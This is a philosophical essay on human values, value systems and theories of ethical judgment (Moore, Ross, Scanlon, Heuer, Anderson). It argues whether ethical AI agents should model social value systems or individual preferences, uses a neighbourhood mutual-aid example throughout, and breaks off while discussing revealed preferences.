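# Human values as the basis of ethical judgment and the case for modelling social value systems in ethical AI agents

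## Values, value systems, preferences and norms

Human values are general conceptions of what is desirable or important, such as fairness, security or honesty, that people use to guide and justify their choices. Psychologists, sociologists and anthropologists have studied values for about a century. Computer scientists have taken them up more recently because they want artificial agents (programs that choose and carry out actions with some independence) to behave acceptably among people. Some of these researchers argue that ethical judgments rest on values, and that people acquire values in the societies they live in. They conclude that an ethical agent needs more than a record of each user's preferences. It also needs a model of a society's values: which ones people hold, what they mean by them, and which they put first.

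### Three definitions of value

The definition of a value that social scientists still quote most readily comes from the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn. His *Values and Value-Orientations in the Theory of Action* (1951) defines a value as "a conception, explicit or implicit", of the desirable, which is distinctive of an individual or group and influences the ends they choose and the means they use. The psychologist Milton Rokeach defined a value as an enduring belief that a way of behaving or an end state is personally or socially preferable to its opposite. Most psychologists now use the theory of Shalom Schwartz, whose *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, written for the European Social Survey, describes values as beliefs tied to feeling. They concern desirable goals, apply across situations and serve as standards for judging actions, policies, people and events.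 People rank values by importance, and the relative importance of the values at stake guides what they do.

Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, compared ten definitions, including one from each of these three writers, and kept what recurs. Values guide behaviour by marking actions or outcomes as desirable or important, and both individuals and groups can hold them. Osman and d'Inverno left open whether a value is a belief, a principle or a conviction, which seems right for building a model. Kluckhohn thought of a value as an abstraction, like "culture", that an observer draws from what people say and do. Rokeach placed it inside the person, among their most central beliefs, but he also held that an observer has to infer it from words and conduct, so both views rely on the same evidence.

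Researchers also disagree about what counts as a value. Rokeach included ways of behaving, such as politeness, alongside end states such as self-respect. Schwartz finds no support for treating ways of behaving as values, although a definition of his that Osman and d'Inverno quote includes them. Schwartz lists hedonism among his ten basic values, but Williams and Albert point out in their two-part encyclopedia article *Values* that Kluckhohn's definition excludes it, because he reserved the word "value" for what people think it proper to want. On his view, a love of comfort becomes a value only when someone is prepared to defend it.

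### Preferences, goals, attitudes and norms

Osman and d'Inverno use the example of a mutual-aid community, whose members offer and ask for help. Suppose the households on one street run such a group, and Marta belongs to it.

Marta would rather walk a neighbour's dog than mow his lawn, because she likes dogs. That is a preference, a ranking of one option over another. Kluckhohn would call it a *mere* preference. In his example, a man named Smith likes spinach better than broccoli. If Smith just likes it, no value is involved, but if he defends his choice by talking about vitamins, it becomes one of his values. Economists and AI researchers generally use "preference" more widely, for any ranking, whatever the reason for it. In that wider sense, Marta and her neighbour Tomas both prefer a fixed rota to a free-for-all. She thinks a rota is fairer, and he wants to know which Saturdays he has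 to himself. Their rankings are the same, so we can't tell from the rankings alone that their reasons differ.

The psychologist Kurt Lewin, whom Steinert (2023) discusses in *Psychology and Value*, distinguished values from goals on the grounds that people can reach a goal but not a value. If Marta wants her fence mended before winter, she reaches her goal once it is mended, but she cannot reach fairness in that way. In his account, people pursue concrete goals, and their values shape how they see the situation and which goals they adopt. Schwartz defines values as goals, but he means goals that hold across situations, so the disagreement is largely about wording.

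Marta also dislikes the app on which the group posts its requests. Her dislike is an attitude, which Rokeach and Smith define in *Attitudes* as a fairly lasting organisation of beliefs about a single object or situation that disposes a person to respond to it in some preferential way. Rokeach guesses that an adult has tens of thousands of beliefs and hundreds of attitudes but only dozens of values. Marta's attitude may express a value, if she worries that the app exposes her older neighbours' addresses, or she may just dislike the colour scheme.

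The group has a rule that nobody asks for more help than they have given. This is a norm, a shared rule or expectation about what members should do. The encyclopedia article *Social Values and Norms* distinguishes values, which concern how desirable something is, from norms, which concern whether it is acceptable. Norms therefore have a threshold. If one member has given ten hours of help and another has given twenty, and each has asked for nine, both have complied equally.

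The value behind the rule is fairness, and the same value can support different rules. In a second community that Osman and d'Inverno describe, volunteers help older people who cannot be expected to return the favour. The rule about balanced exchange would be absurd there, and members instead understand fairness as an even split of the work among the volunteers. Oyserman (2015) makes the same point about whole societies in *Values, Psychology of*, noting that two societies can both value achievement and differ enormously over what to achieve and how. Conversely, Williams and Albert observe that one norm, such as the rule that a teacher must not show favouritism in grading, can draw on equality, honesty and humanitarian concern at once. Some norms, including a good deal of etiquette, are close to arbitrary.

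Values also give people grounds for accepting or rejecting a norm. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) formalises this by giving each agent a minimum acceptable level for every value it holds. The agent can then compare these levels with what a group's norm obliges people to do, and endorse the norm to a greater or lesser degree.

### What makes values a system

A retired man on the street has a bad hip. He has asked for help six times and given none. Tomas thinks the rule should apply to the man as it does to everyone, and Marta thinks the group should carry on helping him. Both care about the man and about fairness, but they rank these values differently.

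A value system is a set of values together with their relative importance to a person or group. This ranking matters when values conflict, which they often do. Schwartz gives the example of going to church, which may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but work against pleasure and independence. How much each value contributes to the decision depends on how relevant it is to the act and how important it is to the person. A list of values doesn't show their order of importance, which can be hard to guess. Three doctors who worked with Osman and d'Inverno all ranked the four standard values of medical ethics in the same order, at least for their own hospital: justice first, then avoiding harm, respect for patients' decisions, and doing good.

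Rokeach assumed that a person can rank every value above or below every other, whereas Schwartz, as Steinert notes, allows ties. Even a strict ranking does not determine how much of one value a person would give up for a little more of another, so computational models usually attach numerical weights to values.

Groups also have value systems, which can be understood in more than one way. Ethel Albert, in her half of the article with Williams, treats a culture's value system as a single construct that describes no individual member, in which the varied values of individuals and subgroups fit together as complementary parts. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, keep the parts separate. They define a society's value system as a shared understanding of what each value means, a set of different rankings of those values,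 and an assignment of each member to one of the rankings. This second account gives the more useful sense of "social value system". It places Marta and Tomas in one society, where they agree about what fairness and care are but fall into different groups.

### Thick and thin concepts

If Marta calls Tomas stingy, she is both saying that he gives less than he could and criticising him for it. Philosophers call concepts that describe and evaluate at once thick, and other examples are honest, cruel, loyal and brave. Thin concepts, such as good, bad, right and wrong, evaluate a thing while saying very little about what it is like. Most words in any list of values are thick or close to it.

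Philosophers disagree about whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept can be separated. If they can, an outsider could learn from a neutral description which acts count as stingy and add the disapproval afterwards. Bernard Williams, who named thick concepts in the 1980s, was among those who doubted this. The sceptics hold that a person must understand why people condemn stinginess before they can tell whether the next, slightly different case is stingy.

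People learn value concepts from those around them, and languages divide these concepts differently. Albert cites a single Navajo word, *hozoni*, that covers what English speakers divide into aesthetic, practical, spiritual, hedonic and ethical value. This is part of the appeal of starting from societies, since an agent that has the word "fairness" but not the local sense of what counts as fair has very little to guide its judgments.

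### Two meanings of "basis"

"Values are the basis of ethical judgment" can be a claim about what people's judgments in fact rest on, which psychologists can investigate, or about what makes a judgment correct, which psychology alone cannot settle.

Schwartz makes the psychological claim that people decide whether actions are good or bad by considering whether they help or hinder what they value. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites the moral psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that fast, automatic intuitions drive most ethical judgments, with little conscious weighing of options against values. The two views are compatible if values influence judgment without people noticing, and Steinert reports that Schwartz thinks they usually do. According to Oyserman, however, values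 seem to affect judgment only when something brings them to mind. People who prize loyalty and authority, for instance, show more trust in government than other people do when thinking about defence spending, but not when thinking about health care. Kluckhohn also conceded that a value is sometimes little more than a rationalisation of something a person wanted anyway. The psychological claim is therefore plausible in a modest form, in which values are one of several influences on ethical judgment.

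Suppose everyone on a street believes newcomers should wait a year before asking for help. A new family asks in its first week, and the neighbours judge that it has behaved badly. Their judgment may well rest on loyalty to long-standing residents. Even if we were certain that it does, we could still wonder whether the family did anything wrong.

The same gap separates what is *valued* from what is *valuable*. A thing is valued if somebody holds it to be important, and valuable if it merits being held so. Kluckhohn defined values by "the desirable", which he insisted was different from the merely desired. But by the desirable he meant what people feel or think it proper to want, which is still a fact about people and so leaves the gap open. What people want, what they think they ought to want, and what they ought to want are three different things, and social scientists who study values measure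 the second. Philosophers have long disputed whether the third depends on human attitudes at all. In the nineteenth century, Hermann Lotze thought that value is objective and that people detect it through feeling, while Wilhelm Windelband thought that there would be no value without will and feeling. Yet even Windelband, as Steinert reads him, held that value and people's valuations can differ.

### Ethical agents and the argument in steps

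The phrase "ethical artificial agent" also has a stronger and a weaker sense. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) describes the stronger sense, in which an artificial moral agent would be a moral being, bound by the same standards as humans, and would share human values rather than merely conform to them. Nobody knows whether such an agent can be built, and if it were, its values might differ from ours. The weaker sense is the usual one in computing. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use "artificial moral agent" for any autonomous system that can behave and reason in line with moral and societal values. They call an agent value-aware if it represents values explicitly and can reason about how its actions bear on them. The case for modelling social values needs only the weaker sense, so it does not depend on whether machines have minds.

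With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. When people judge an act right or wrong, their judgment rests in fact on values they hold, whether or not they notice. (Empirical)
2. A correct ethical judgment gives proper weight to the values at stake. (Moral)
3. People learn values from one another, largely share an understanding of what those values mean, and differ in how they rank them, often by group. (Empirical)
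4. A record of individual preferences leaves out the values behind them, or does not hold them in a form that an agent can apply to new situations. (Empirical, and partly a matter of definition)
5. The values that members of a society hold have enough moral authority that an agent acting among those people ought to take them into account. (Moral)
6. Designers can represent a society's value systems, and combine them where one decision must serve everyone, well enough for agents to act on the result. (Empirical)
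7. Therefore, designers of ethical artificial agents should model social value systems, and not individual preferences alone. (Moral)

The conclusion is about what designers should do, so it does not follow from the empirical premises alone. Most of its moral support comes from premise 5. Premise 2 does not establish premise 5, because a society may hold values that are not worth holding. Someone could also accept premise 5 and reject premise 2, on the grounds that people are entitled to have the machines around them respect their values, whether or not those values make any judgment correct.

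The conclusion is that an ethical agent should model social value systems, not that it should obey them. An agent that schedules help on Marta's street could accurately represent the neighbours' view of newcomers, use it to predict who will be annoyed, and still put the new family on the rota.

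## Whether ethical judgment rests on values, reasons, duties or agreement

Premise 2 of the argument is that a correct ethical judgment gives proper weight to the values at stake. Many moral philosophers would not accept this account of correctness as it stands. Some think that values come first and explain why acts are right. Others begin with reasons, with duties or with principles that people could agree to live by, and either derive values from these or give values a smaller role.

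A single case helps to separate the positions. Marta has promised the retired man with the bad hip that she will clear his garden path on Saturday morning. On Saturday another neighbour, to whom she has promised nothing, asks for help with a job that would do slightly more good. Marta has time to help only one of them, and she cannot reach the man to ask him to release her from the promise. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, described a case like this in which keeping the promise produces 1,000 units of good for one person, breaking it produces 1,001 units for another, and the other effects are of equal value. Ross assumed that there is a definite amount of good, though he did not think anyone could measure it this finely.

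### Right acts as the acts that do most good

G. E. Moore's theory is the simplest of those that put value first. In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he defined a person's duty as the action that will cause more good to exist in the universe than any possible alternative. He reached this definition by elimination. He thought that to call an act someone's absolute duty is to say that it is unique in respect of value. The act can't be the only valuable thing in the world, or the most valuable, because the same would then be true of every dutiful act, which is a contradiction. It must therefore be unique in that the whole world will be better if the person does it than if they do anything else. The act's effects count towards the world's value just as much as the act itself, so even justice is a duty only when the universe gains more by it than it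 loses.

Moore's theory is more attractive than the older utilitarian view that pleasure alone is good. Ross, who rejected both, called the change a great advance, since good character and an understanding of the world seem at least as good as pleasure. A follower of Moore can also count fairness and friendship as goods. The theory is further supported by the simple idea that it could hardly be right to choose a worse outcome over a better one. Rowland (2022), in *Value-First Accounts of Reasons and Fit*, describes people as "spellbound" by this idea.

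Some of the appeal of Moore's view comes from an ambiguity in the phrase "the best action". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* points out that Moore's opponents can agree that people should always do the best action. A can opener is good if it opens cans well, regardless of how much better it makes the world. An action might similarly be good as an action. Moore needs the stronger claim that the best action is whichever one leads to the best world.

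Moore acknowledged later in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct* that to show an act is a duty, we would need to know all its effects, and those of every alternative, through an infinite future. His definition is also open to an argument he had used against people who defined "good" as "pleasant". He had objected that we can grant that a thing is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, the same argument works for "right" and "duty". Someone can grant that an act will produce the most good and still ask whether it is right, so the two phrases do not seem to mean the same thing. Ross thought that Moore took a more plausible position in his later *Ethics*, that we see directly, without proof, that the right acts and the acts with the best results are the same.

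### Values as the source of reasons

One way to put values first is to hold that they explain reasons, a more modest view that doesn't require anyone to maximise anything. The cruelty of a remark is why there is reason not to make it, and the beauty of a valley is why there is reason to protect it. If values in turn depend on ordinary facts, such as what the remark was and whom it hurt, then facts form the bottom layer, values the middle and reasons the top. *Value, Reasons, and Oughts* calls this the "layer-cake conception", a phrase it borrows from Jonathan Dancy.

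Joseph Raz and Ulrike Heuer defend views of this kind. In *Explaining Reasons*, Heuer (2006) argues that nobody can understand an evaluative concept, even partly, without understanding some of the reasons that go with it. Someone who has no idea why there are reasons against cruelty does not yet know what cruelty is. Similarly, Raz said that to understand what is good about a party, we have to know when there is reason to go and how people behave there. But for Heuer, giving reasons is only one aspect of a value. Cruelty is also a particular way of treating someone and a particular kind of experience for the person treated that way. These other aspects explain why we have reason to avoid it.

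This suits thick concepts, because the descriptive part of "cruel" or "loyal" gives the explanation some content. It is less clear that every reason rests on a value. Rowland gives the example of someone with excellent evidence that a football pitch has 8,294,400 blades of grass. They have reason to believe it, but it is hard to find any value in the number or the belief. It can also be fitting to envy an enviable person, although envy does not seem good in itself. Neither example counts much against a view about reasons for action, which is all that premise 2 needs.

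### Values known through feeling

Moore and Heuer leave open how people come to know which things are valuable. In the early twentieth century, Max Scheler argued that they know it through feeling. He started from Franz Brentano's view that a thing is good if it is correct to love it. Scheler thought that careful attention to our emotional experience shows us what values are in general, what is valuable in a particular case, and how values rank. From lowest to highest, the ranks are pleasure; the useful; the noble; the good, the true and the beautiful; and the sacred. He held that people ought to promote the higher values over the lower. Nicolai Hartmann adopted much of this view and added that values exist independently of the people who feel them, much as numbers do for a Platonist.

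Scheler and Hartmann argued partly against Immanuel Kant, who tested actions by asking whether a person could will the principle behind them as a universal law. They thought a purely formal test leaves out what our actions are for. This is a fair complaint against anyone who hopes to derive all of ethics from such a test. But their own method is no more secure. Scheler allowed that feelings can distort the order of values and that some people are blind to certain values. If Marta feels that the noble ranks above the useful and Tomas doesn't, each can call the other value-blind.

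### Anderson's plural ways of valuing

Elizabeth Anderson keeps the connection between value and feeling but rejects a single ranking of values. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (Anderson, 1995), she describes valuing something as having a complex of positive attitudes towards it, which come with standards for how to perceive it, feel about it, think about it and act towards it. For example, parents' love for their children consists in noticing what they need, being alarmed when they are hurt and giving weight to their welfare when making plans.

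Anderson distinguishes valuing a thing from judging that it is good. In one of Anderson's examples, a woman laughs at a racist joke and is embarrassed at having laughed. She was amused, but she judges that the joke did not merit amusement. For Anderson, to judge something good is to judge that it makes sense to value it. People find out whether it does by giving one another reasons, aiming to reach a point of view from which others could also endorse the response. Anderson also holds that many ways of valuing need a social setting. For instance, a person can honour a guest only among people who recognise certain gestures as honouring.

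Anderson's central claim is that there are many proper ways to value things. We respect some things, admire others and delight in others, and what merits one of these responses often does not merit another. People admire athletes only if the athletes have skill and dedication, whereas parents can love a baby without requiring it to meet any standard. She thinks that anyone who tries to reduce these responses to a single attitude, such as desire, loses the terms people use to make sense of their own emotions.

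Bringing about more of a thing is not always the right way to value it. Philip Pettit distinguishes values that we should promote from values that call for some other response. If friendships were simply something to have more of, for example, a person would do well to neglect one old friend to make two new ones, and that seems to misunderstand what is good about having a friend.

Anderson also explains why two people may put different values first without either being mistaken. She thinks people's considered values depend on their ideals of the kind of person they should be. A trade unionist aspires to solidarity and a connoisseur to discernment, and no single life has room for every worthwhile ideal. If she is right, an outsider who finds that groups in a society rank the same values differently should not assume that at least one ranking is wrong.

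Her theory is hard to place in the larger dispute. She puts values at the centre of ethical judgment, but she holds that a thing is valuable because it makes sense to value it, which is a claim about what is reasonable. Suikkanen, in *Buck-Passing Accounts of Value*, therefore lists her among the philosophers who explain value through the responses we have reason to give.

### Scanlon's buck-passing account

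The best-known theory of that sort comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his account, to call something good is to say that it has other properties that provide reasons for responding to it in certain ways. It is called the buck-passing account because those other properties, not goodness itself, provide the reasons. Related theories are much older than Scanlon's. Rabinowicz, in *Value*, describes a long tradition on which to be valuable is to be a fitting object of favouring.

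Scanlon's main argument is that a thing's goodness adds no reason to those its other properties already give. Suppose a friend asks why she should go to a certain resort, and we mention the quiet hotel, the clean beach, the warm weather and the restaurants. It would be odd to add that the resort is also good, as if that were a further reason. Scanlon also argues that goodness cannot be the only reason, since a good resort and a good piece of cancer research seem to have no single reason-giving property in common.

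Suikkanen adds that Scanlon's account is economical, because it explains value using only reasons and responses, which we need in our picture of the world anyway. It also explains why no list of natural facts settles whether a thing is good. Even if coffee made everyone happy, we would still have to judge whether that is a reason to drink it. Suikkanen concedes that this second advantage may be slight, because whether something is a reason is just as open a question, and whatever explains that openness may also explain why questions about value are open.

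I think the argument about the resort shows less than it seems to. It may show that goodness provides no extra reason, but, as Suikkanen notes, goodness could be some different property that also provides none. Heuer goes further and argues that, for all the argument shows, goodness may still provide reasons. Suppose she goes to a Tom Stoppard play because it will be entertaining. More specifically, it will be funny, and more specifically still, it is witty about a philosopher's vanities. "Entertaining" adds nothing to "witty about a philosopher's vanities", but it is still a good reason to go. If we discarded every reason that could be replaced by a more specific one, only the most specific description would remain, and there may be no such description. Heuer concludes that "good" can relate to "pleasant" as "entertaining" relates to "witty".

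### The wrong kind of reason

Buck-passers, who hold that being good is having properties that provide reasons for favouring, also need a way to exclude reasons of the wrong kind. If an evil demon threatened to destroy the world unless everyone wanted another world war, everyone would seem to have a strong reason to want one, but the threat wouldn't make a world war any better.

Some of them distinguish reasons that concern the object of an attitude from reasons that concern the attitude itself. The demon's threat bears on whether wanting a war is useful, not on what a war would be like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a doubt about whether this distinction is general enough. If the demon threatens a chess player's family unless she cheats, she may have every reason to cheat, but cheating is still not a correct move. This seems to be the same problem, even though the reason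 is for an action rather than an attitude. In *Value and Reasons to Favour*, Way prefers to reject the examples. One could say, for instance, that the threat gives people a reason to make themselves want a war if they can, which is different from a reason to want one.

Heuer thinks her own account avoids the difficulty. For her, a property is evaluative only if understanding it requires understanding that it provides reasons which do not derive from other reasons. Our reason to obey the demon derives entirely from the harm he threatens, so it does not make wars valuable.

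### Whether plain facts can be reasons

More broadly, Heuer objects to the idea that a non-evaluative fact can be a reason on its own. If Bert leaves a party early and explains that it was almost midnight, the time gives him a reason only because he had promised to be home by half past twelve. Heuer traces that reason to the value of keeping promises.

Derek Parfit offered a harder example, in which a building is on fire and someone can save her life only by jumping into the canal. This plain fact seems to give her a reason to jump. Heuer replies that it depends on whether she has reason to go on living. Heuer imagines that Claudia has lost her job and her long-term relationship on the same day. We might wonder whether Claudia has much to live for, until we learn that the relationship was abusive and that she had stayed in a dull, badly paid job only because the relationship left her too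 worn out to look for another. We change our minds because the relationship was abusive and the work unrewarding, and these are evaluative facts. Heuer thinks that for any set of plain facts that seems to provide a reason, we could add further facts that cancel it. The fact that an act is cruel, however, always counts against it. If rough treatment turns out to have been medically necessary, we conclude that it wasn't cruel.

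Heuer says that her argument generalises from examples, and severe pain is an awkward one. It seems to be a plain fact about experience, yet it always gives us a reason to avoid it. She answers that it is an evaluative property after all, because nobody can understand what severe pain is without understanding that there is reason to avoid it. That may be right, but she defends her claim partly by stretching the word "evaluative".

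Way, by contrast, argues that buck-passers better explain why any respect in which an outcome is good is also a reason to favour it. The pleasure of smoking, for example, is one good thing about taking it up, and so a reason to want to, although the damage to health outweighs it. This follows directly if being good in some respect just is providing a reason for favouring. Someone who explains reasons by values has to say more, and Way finds the two explanations he considers less straightforward, though he does not claim that no better one is possible.

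Neither side has a decisive argument, and the two are closer than the literature might suggest. Heuer accepts that her proposal may amount to a qualification of Scanlon's account as far as logical relations go, but she disagrees with him about whether value explains reasons or reasons explain value. She thinks we can say something about why cruelty gives us reasons, whereas for buck-passers, she argues, the existence of a reason is a brute fact. Marta and Tomas could take opposite sides on this question and still agree about everything that happens on their street.

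### Duties that limit the pursuit of the good

Kantians disagree with Moore about what people should do, because they hold that some duties limit what a person may do in pursuit of good results. Kant's most familiar example is a promise made with no intention of keeping it. If everyone made such promises whenever it suited them, nobody would believe a promise, so a person cannot consistently make one while willing that everyone do the same. The argument does not depend on how much good the promise would do. According to Ross, Kant held that duties of "perfect obligation", such as keeping promises, paying debts and telling the truth, allow no exception for the sake of duties of "imperfect obligation", such as relieving distress.

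Kant also held that rational agents have a dignity and not a price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several readings of this claim. Respect for a person might have infinite value, or it might take priority over any other benefit, however large. On a weaker reading, a life has no single value in trade-offs, and it counts for more when someone proposes to take it than when someone proposes to save it. It would then be wrong to kill one person to save one other, but it might be permissible to kill one to save some larger number.

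A Kantian can still appeal to values. Suikkanen counts Kant as an early buck-passer, because Kant explained the good as what a person guided by reason would will, and Barbara Herman reads his whole ethics as resting on value. Most Kantians, however, deny that we can work out our duties by first adding up the good.

Ross also denied this, but he was less strict than Kant. He complained that on Moore's theory, the only morally significant relation my neighbours have to me is that they might benefit from what I do. But a neighbour may also be my creditor, my friend or someone to whom I have made a promise, and each of these relations creates what Ross called a prima facie duty. He meant a real feature of an act, not just an apparent one, that makes the act our duty unless some other morally significant feature outweighs it. He listed duties to keep promises, to make up for wrongs we have done,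 to return services, to distribute happiness according to merit, to help others, to improve ourselves and to avoid harming people. He thought the duty to avoid harming people was generally stricter than the duty to help them.

Ross offered no formula for resolving conflicts between such duties. He thought a person should study the situation as fully as she can and form an opinion, which may well be wrong, about which duty is more pressing. Critics complain that this is unsystematic. Ross answered that Moore is no better off when he compares an amount of knowledge with an amount of pleasure, which seems to me a good reply. Readers may be more doubtful about Ross's evidence, the considered convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people. He regarded these convictions as the data of ethics and the product of many generations' reflection, but he allowed that some must be rejected when they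 conflict with others that stand up better to scrutiny.

### Principles that no one could reasonably reject

Scanlon's book also contains a theory of wrongness, contractualism, which is independent of his buck-passing account. It holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles for governing behaviour that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. This agreement is hypothetical, so if everyone on Marta's street voted to let people off their promises on Saturdays, the vote would not show that breaking them was permissible, because someone might still have good grounds to object.

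To test a principle, we ask what objection each person affected by it could make, and compare that with the objections others could make to the alternatives. In Scanlon's version, these are the objections of individuals, and small ones do not add up across people. He imagines that heavy equipment has fallen on a technician in a television station during a World Cup match. Freeing him at once would cut off the broadcast to millions of viewers. If their enjoyment added up, a large enough number of viewers would justify leaving him in pain until the match was over. Scanlon thinks we should free him however many people are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his.

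A common objection to contractualism is that if people could reasonably reject a principle because it permits cruelty, then the cruelty already makes the act wrong, and asking what people could reject adds nothing. Contractualists can reply that the grounds for rejecting a principle are the burdens it places on people, such as pain or the loss of something they rely on, and that wrongness depends on how these burdens compare. But to explain what makes a burden serious, they still need to know what people have reason to care about. Contractualism therefore still relies on values, though not as the direct measure of right and wrong.

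### Marta's promise

On Moore's theory, Marta should break her promise, since breaking it would produce 1,001 units of good and keeping it would produce 1,000. Ross thought that hardly anyone believes this, and that only a much greater difference would justify breaking the promise.

Moore's defenders can try to avoid the conclusion by pointing to trust. A broken promise weakens people's confidence in promises generally, and a kept one strengthens it, so the other effects are never equal. Ross answered with simple algebra. Suppose keeping the promise adds *x* units of good through its effect on trust, and breaking it takes away *y*. Keeping it then produces 1,000 + *x*, and breaking it produces 1,001 − *y*, so Marta should keep it if *x* + *y* is more than 1. But if *x* + *y* is 50, raising the value of the other job to 1,051 units restores the one-unit advantage, and Marta must again break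 her word for a trivial gain. Ross also imagined two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Nobody else's trust is at stake, yet the promise still seems to bind.

A better defence is to count a broken promise as bad in itself. Moore's theory allows this because it includes an act's own value in the total, and if the breach is bad enough, the theory gives the same verdict as Ross's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses murder to explain why a difficulty remains. If murders are bad in themselves, two are worse than one, so a person ought to commit one murder to prevent two others, yet most people think she shouldn't. By the same reasoning, Marta ought to break her promise whenever that would stop two neighbours from breaking equally serious promises. Our convictions about this are weaker than they are about murder, but it does seem that the man could complain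 that she had given *him* her word.

Some philosophers respond by ranking outcomes separately for each person. On this view, Marta's own broken promises are worse relative to her than other people's are, and the same is true of Tomas and his. The ranking must also vary with time, since otherwise it would favour Marta breaking one promise today to prevent two future breaches of her own. The theory then yields the verdicts that Ross wanted, but only by giving up Moore's idea of a single total of good that everyone should increase. Philosophers also disagree about whether value relative to a person exists.

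Most of the other views support Marta clearing the path, or are at least consistent with it, for different reasons. Ross thinks she has a duty to the man that one extra unit of benefit can't outweigh. A contractualist would look beyond the two jobs, which are worth almost the same to each neighbour, to the general principle. People need to rely on promises, so they could reasonably reject a principle that let anyone break one whenever a slightly better use of the morning turned up. Rule consequentialists judge moral codes by how good the results would be if everyone internalised them. Rowland reports that Brad Hooker thinks the best code is a common-sense one much like Ross's, which would count against breaking the promise. Anderson's account leaves room for saying that Marta would fail to respect the man if she treated her promise to him as just one more possible benefit. Scheler's ladder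 helps less, unless there is some reason to place keeping faith above being useful.

Heuer's view offers an explanation of where Marta's reason comes from, though it does not settle how strong that reason is. In an objection that Rowland discusses, Benjamin Kiesewetter argues that even if keeping promises is always valuable in some way, our reason for keeping one is sometimes just that we made it. Rowland suggests in reply that Marta's having promised may be what makes it good for her to clear the path. The promise would then be her reason, and the value would still help explain why. Marta would do the same thing on Saturday whether Kiesewetter or Rowland is right.

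If the other neighbour has had a serious accident and needs Marta's help at once, Moore, Ross and contractualists can all agree that she should go, because the benefit is now very large and nobody could reasonably insist on a principle that kept her in the garden. A strict Kantian would disagree, at least on Ross's account of Kant, because helping is an imperfect duty and cannot override a perfect one. When the gain is tiny, by contrast, it is Moore's simple theory that gives a different verdict from the others. Buck-passers and those who explain reasons by values can agree in both cases, because both can accept that a promise is a reason and that an accident is a stronger one.

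### What an agent has to represent

Someone designing an agent to help on Marta's street doesn't have to settle whether values explain reasons, because buck-passers use substantive values as much as anyone. When Jay Wallace objected that "pleasant" is already an evaluative description of a resort, Scanlon agreed that specific evaluative properties like this one often provide reasons, and maintained only that goodness itself does not. So an agent built by a buck-passer would still need to tell when an arrangement is unfair or a message is cruel.

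The dispute over duties matters more. Many value-aware agents attach a weight to each value and choose the option with the highest score. If the scores measure only how good the outcomes are, such an agent has the structure of Moore's theory and would have Marta drop the man for the sake of one unit. Adding promise-keeping as a value with a substantial weight would fix that, but not the case in which one broken promise prevents two others, unless the agent also tracks whose promises they are. Contractualists would also require it to track who bears each burden, because a total does not distinguish one person's agony from a million people's mild disappointment.

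According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Graham Oddie and Peter Milne proved in 1991 that, under fairly minimal assumptions, there is a single ranking of outcomes, the same for everyone, that always gives the right verdicts about what each person should do. A designer could therefore, in principle, represent duties within a ranking of outcomes. But the proof does not show that this ranking is an independently plausible account of which outcomes are better, and Shyam Nair has argued that it cannot be. If he is right, a designer who asked people how much they care about loyalty, fairness and kindness would have no reason to expect their answers to produce that ranking.

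Duties may still be connected to values. Hurka's *Value Theory* describes a view on which the value of life gives us a duty to preserve it and a separate, stronger duty not to destroy it. On this view, a duty that limits how we pursue the good is still a way of respecting the good. This is close to Anderson's idea that different values call for different responses. It would save premise 2, provided that giving a value its proper weight can mean respecting it as well as producing more of it. The designer would then have to record how people should respond to each value as well as how important it is. In Marta's case, the record would have to include that she made her promise to the man with the bad hip, not to the neighbour who rang on Saturday.

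## The case for aligning agents with individual preferences

A designer who tried to record every value that matters on Marta's street, and how people should respond to each, would have to take sides in disputes philosophers have not settled. Many economists and AI researchers think there is a simpler way. On the preference-based view, people's preferences, in the economists' wide sense of the word, adequately represent their values, and AI should satisfy those preferences.

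In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise this view, which they call preferentist, and divide it into four theses. The first two are that people act, at least roughly, to satisfy their preferences as fully as they can, and that rational agents maximise expected utility. The other two are that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system serving many people should satisfy their preferences in aggregate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe these theses as a cluster of views, and think that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them.

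### Why preferences appeal

The economist John Harsanyi defended the view on moral grounds. *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (Harsanyi, 1977) endorses a principle he called preference autonomy, which holds that the ultimate criterion of what is good or bad for someone can only be that person's own wants and preferences. Older utilitarians had used pleasure as the criterion, but people also want other things. Someone who gives a friend a present, for example, mainly wants to please the friend. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi added that we want real success and real love, not an illusion of them, even if we could never detect the illusion. He also objected to Moore's longer list of goods, because he thought it very unclear which states of mind belong on such a list and couldn't see how to prove to people who want something else that they ought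 to want these.

A designer who starts from preferences does not need to settle any of this. If Marta wants to spend her time with dogs and Tomas wants his Saturdays free, the agent can help both without deciding whose life is better.

Harsanyi also gave a reason to be wary of a society's values. He observed that most people who grew up in slave-holding, warlike or caste societies had a clear moral intuition that their society's practices were justified. An agent that learned its values from a slave-holding society might well learn that slavery was justified. If it instead gave equal weight to everyone's preferences, it would at least have to count the preferences of the slaves.

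The remaining attraction of preferences is practical, since other people can observe what a person chooses, whereas happiness is private. Harsanyi thought this was one of the two main reasons economists turned from happiness to preferences.

### From choices to numbers

Economists call the rankings they infer from choices revealed preferences. If Marta walks the dog when she could have mown the lawn, an economist infers that she ranks walking the dog at least as high. These inferences fit together only if her choices are consistent, which economists usually test with the weak axiom of revealed preference. Marta violates the axiom if, on another occasion when both options are available, she chooses to mow the lawn but not to walk the dog.

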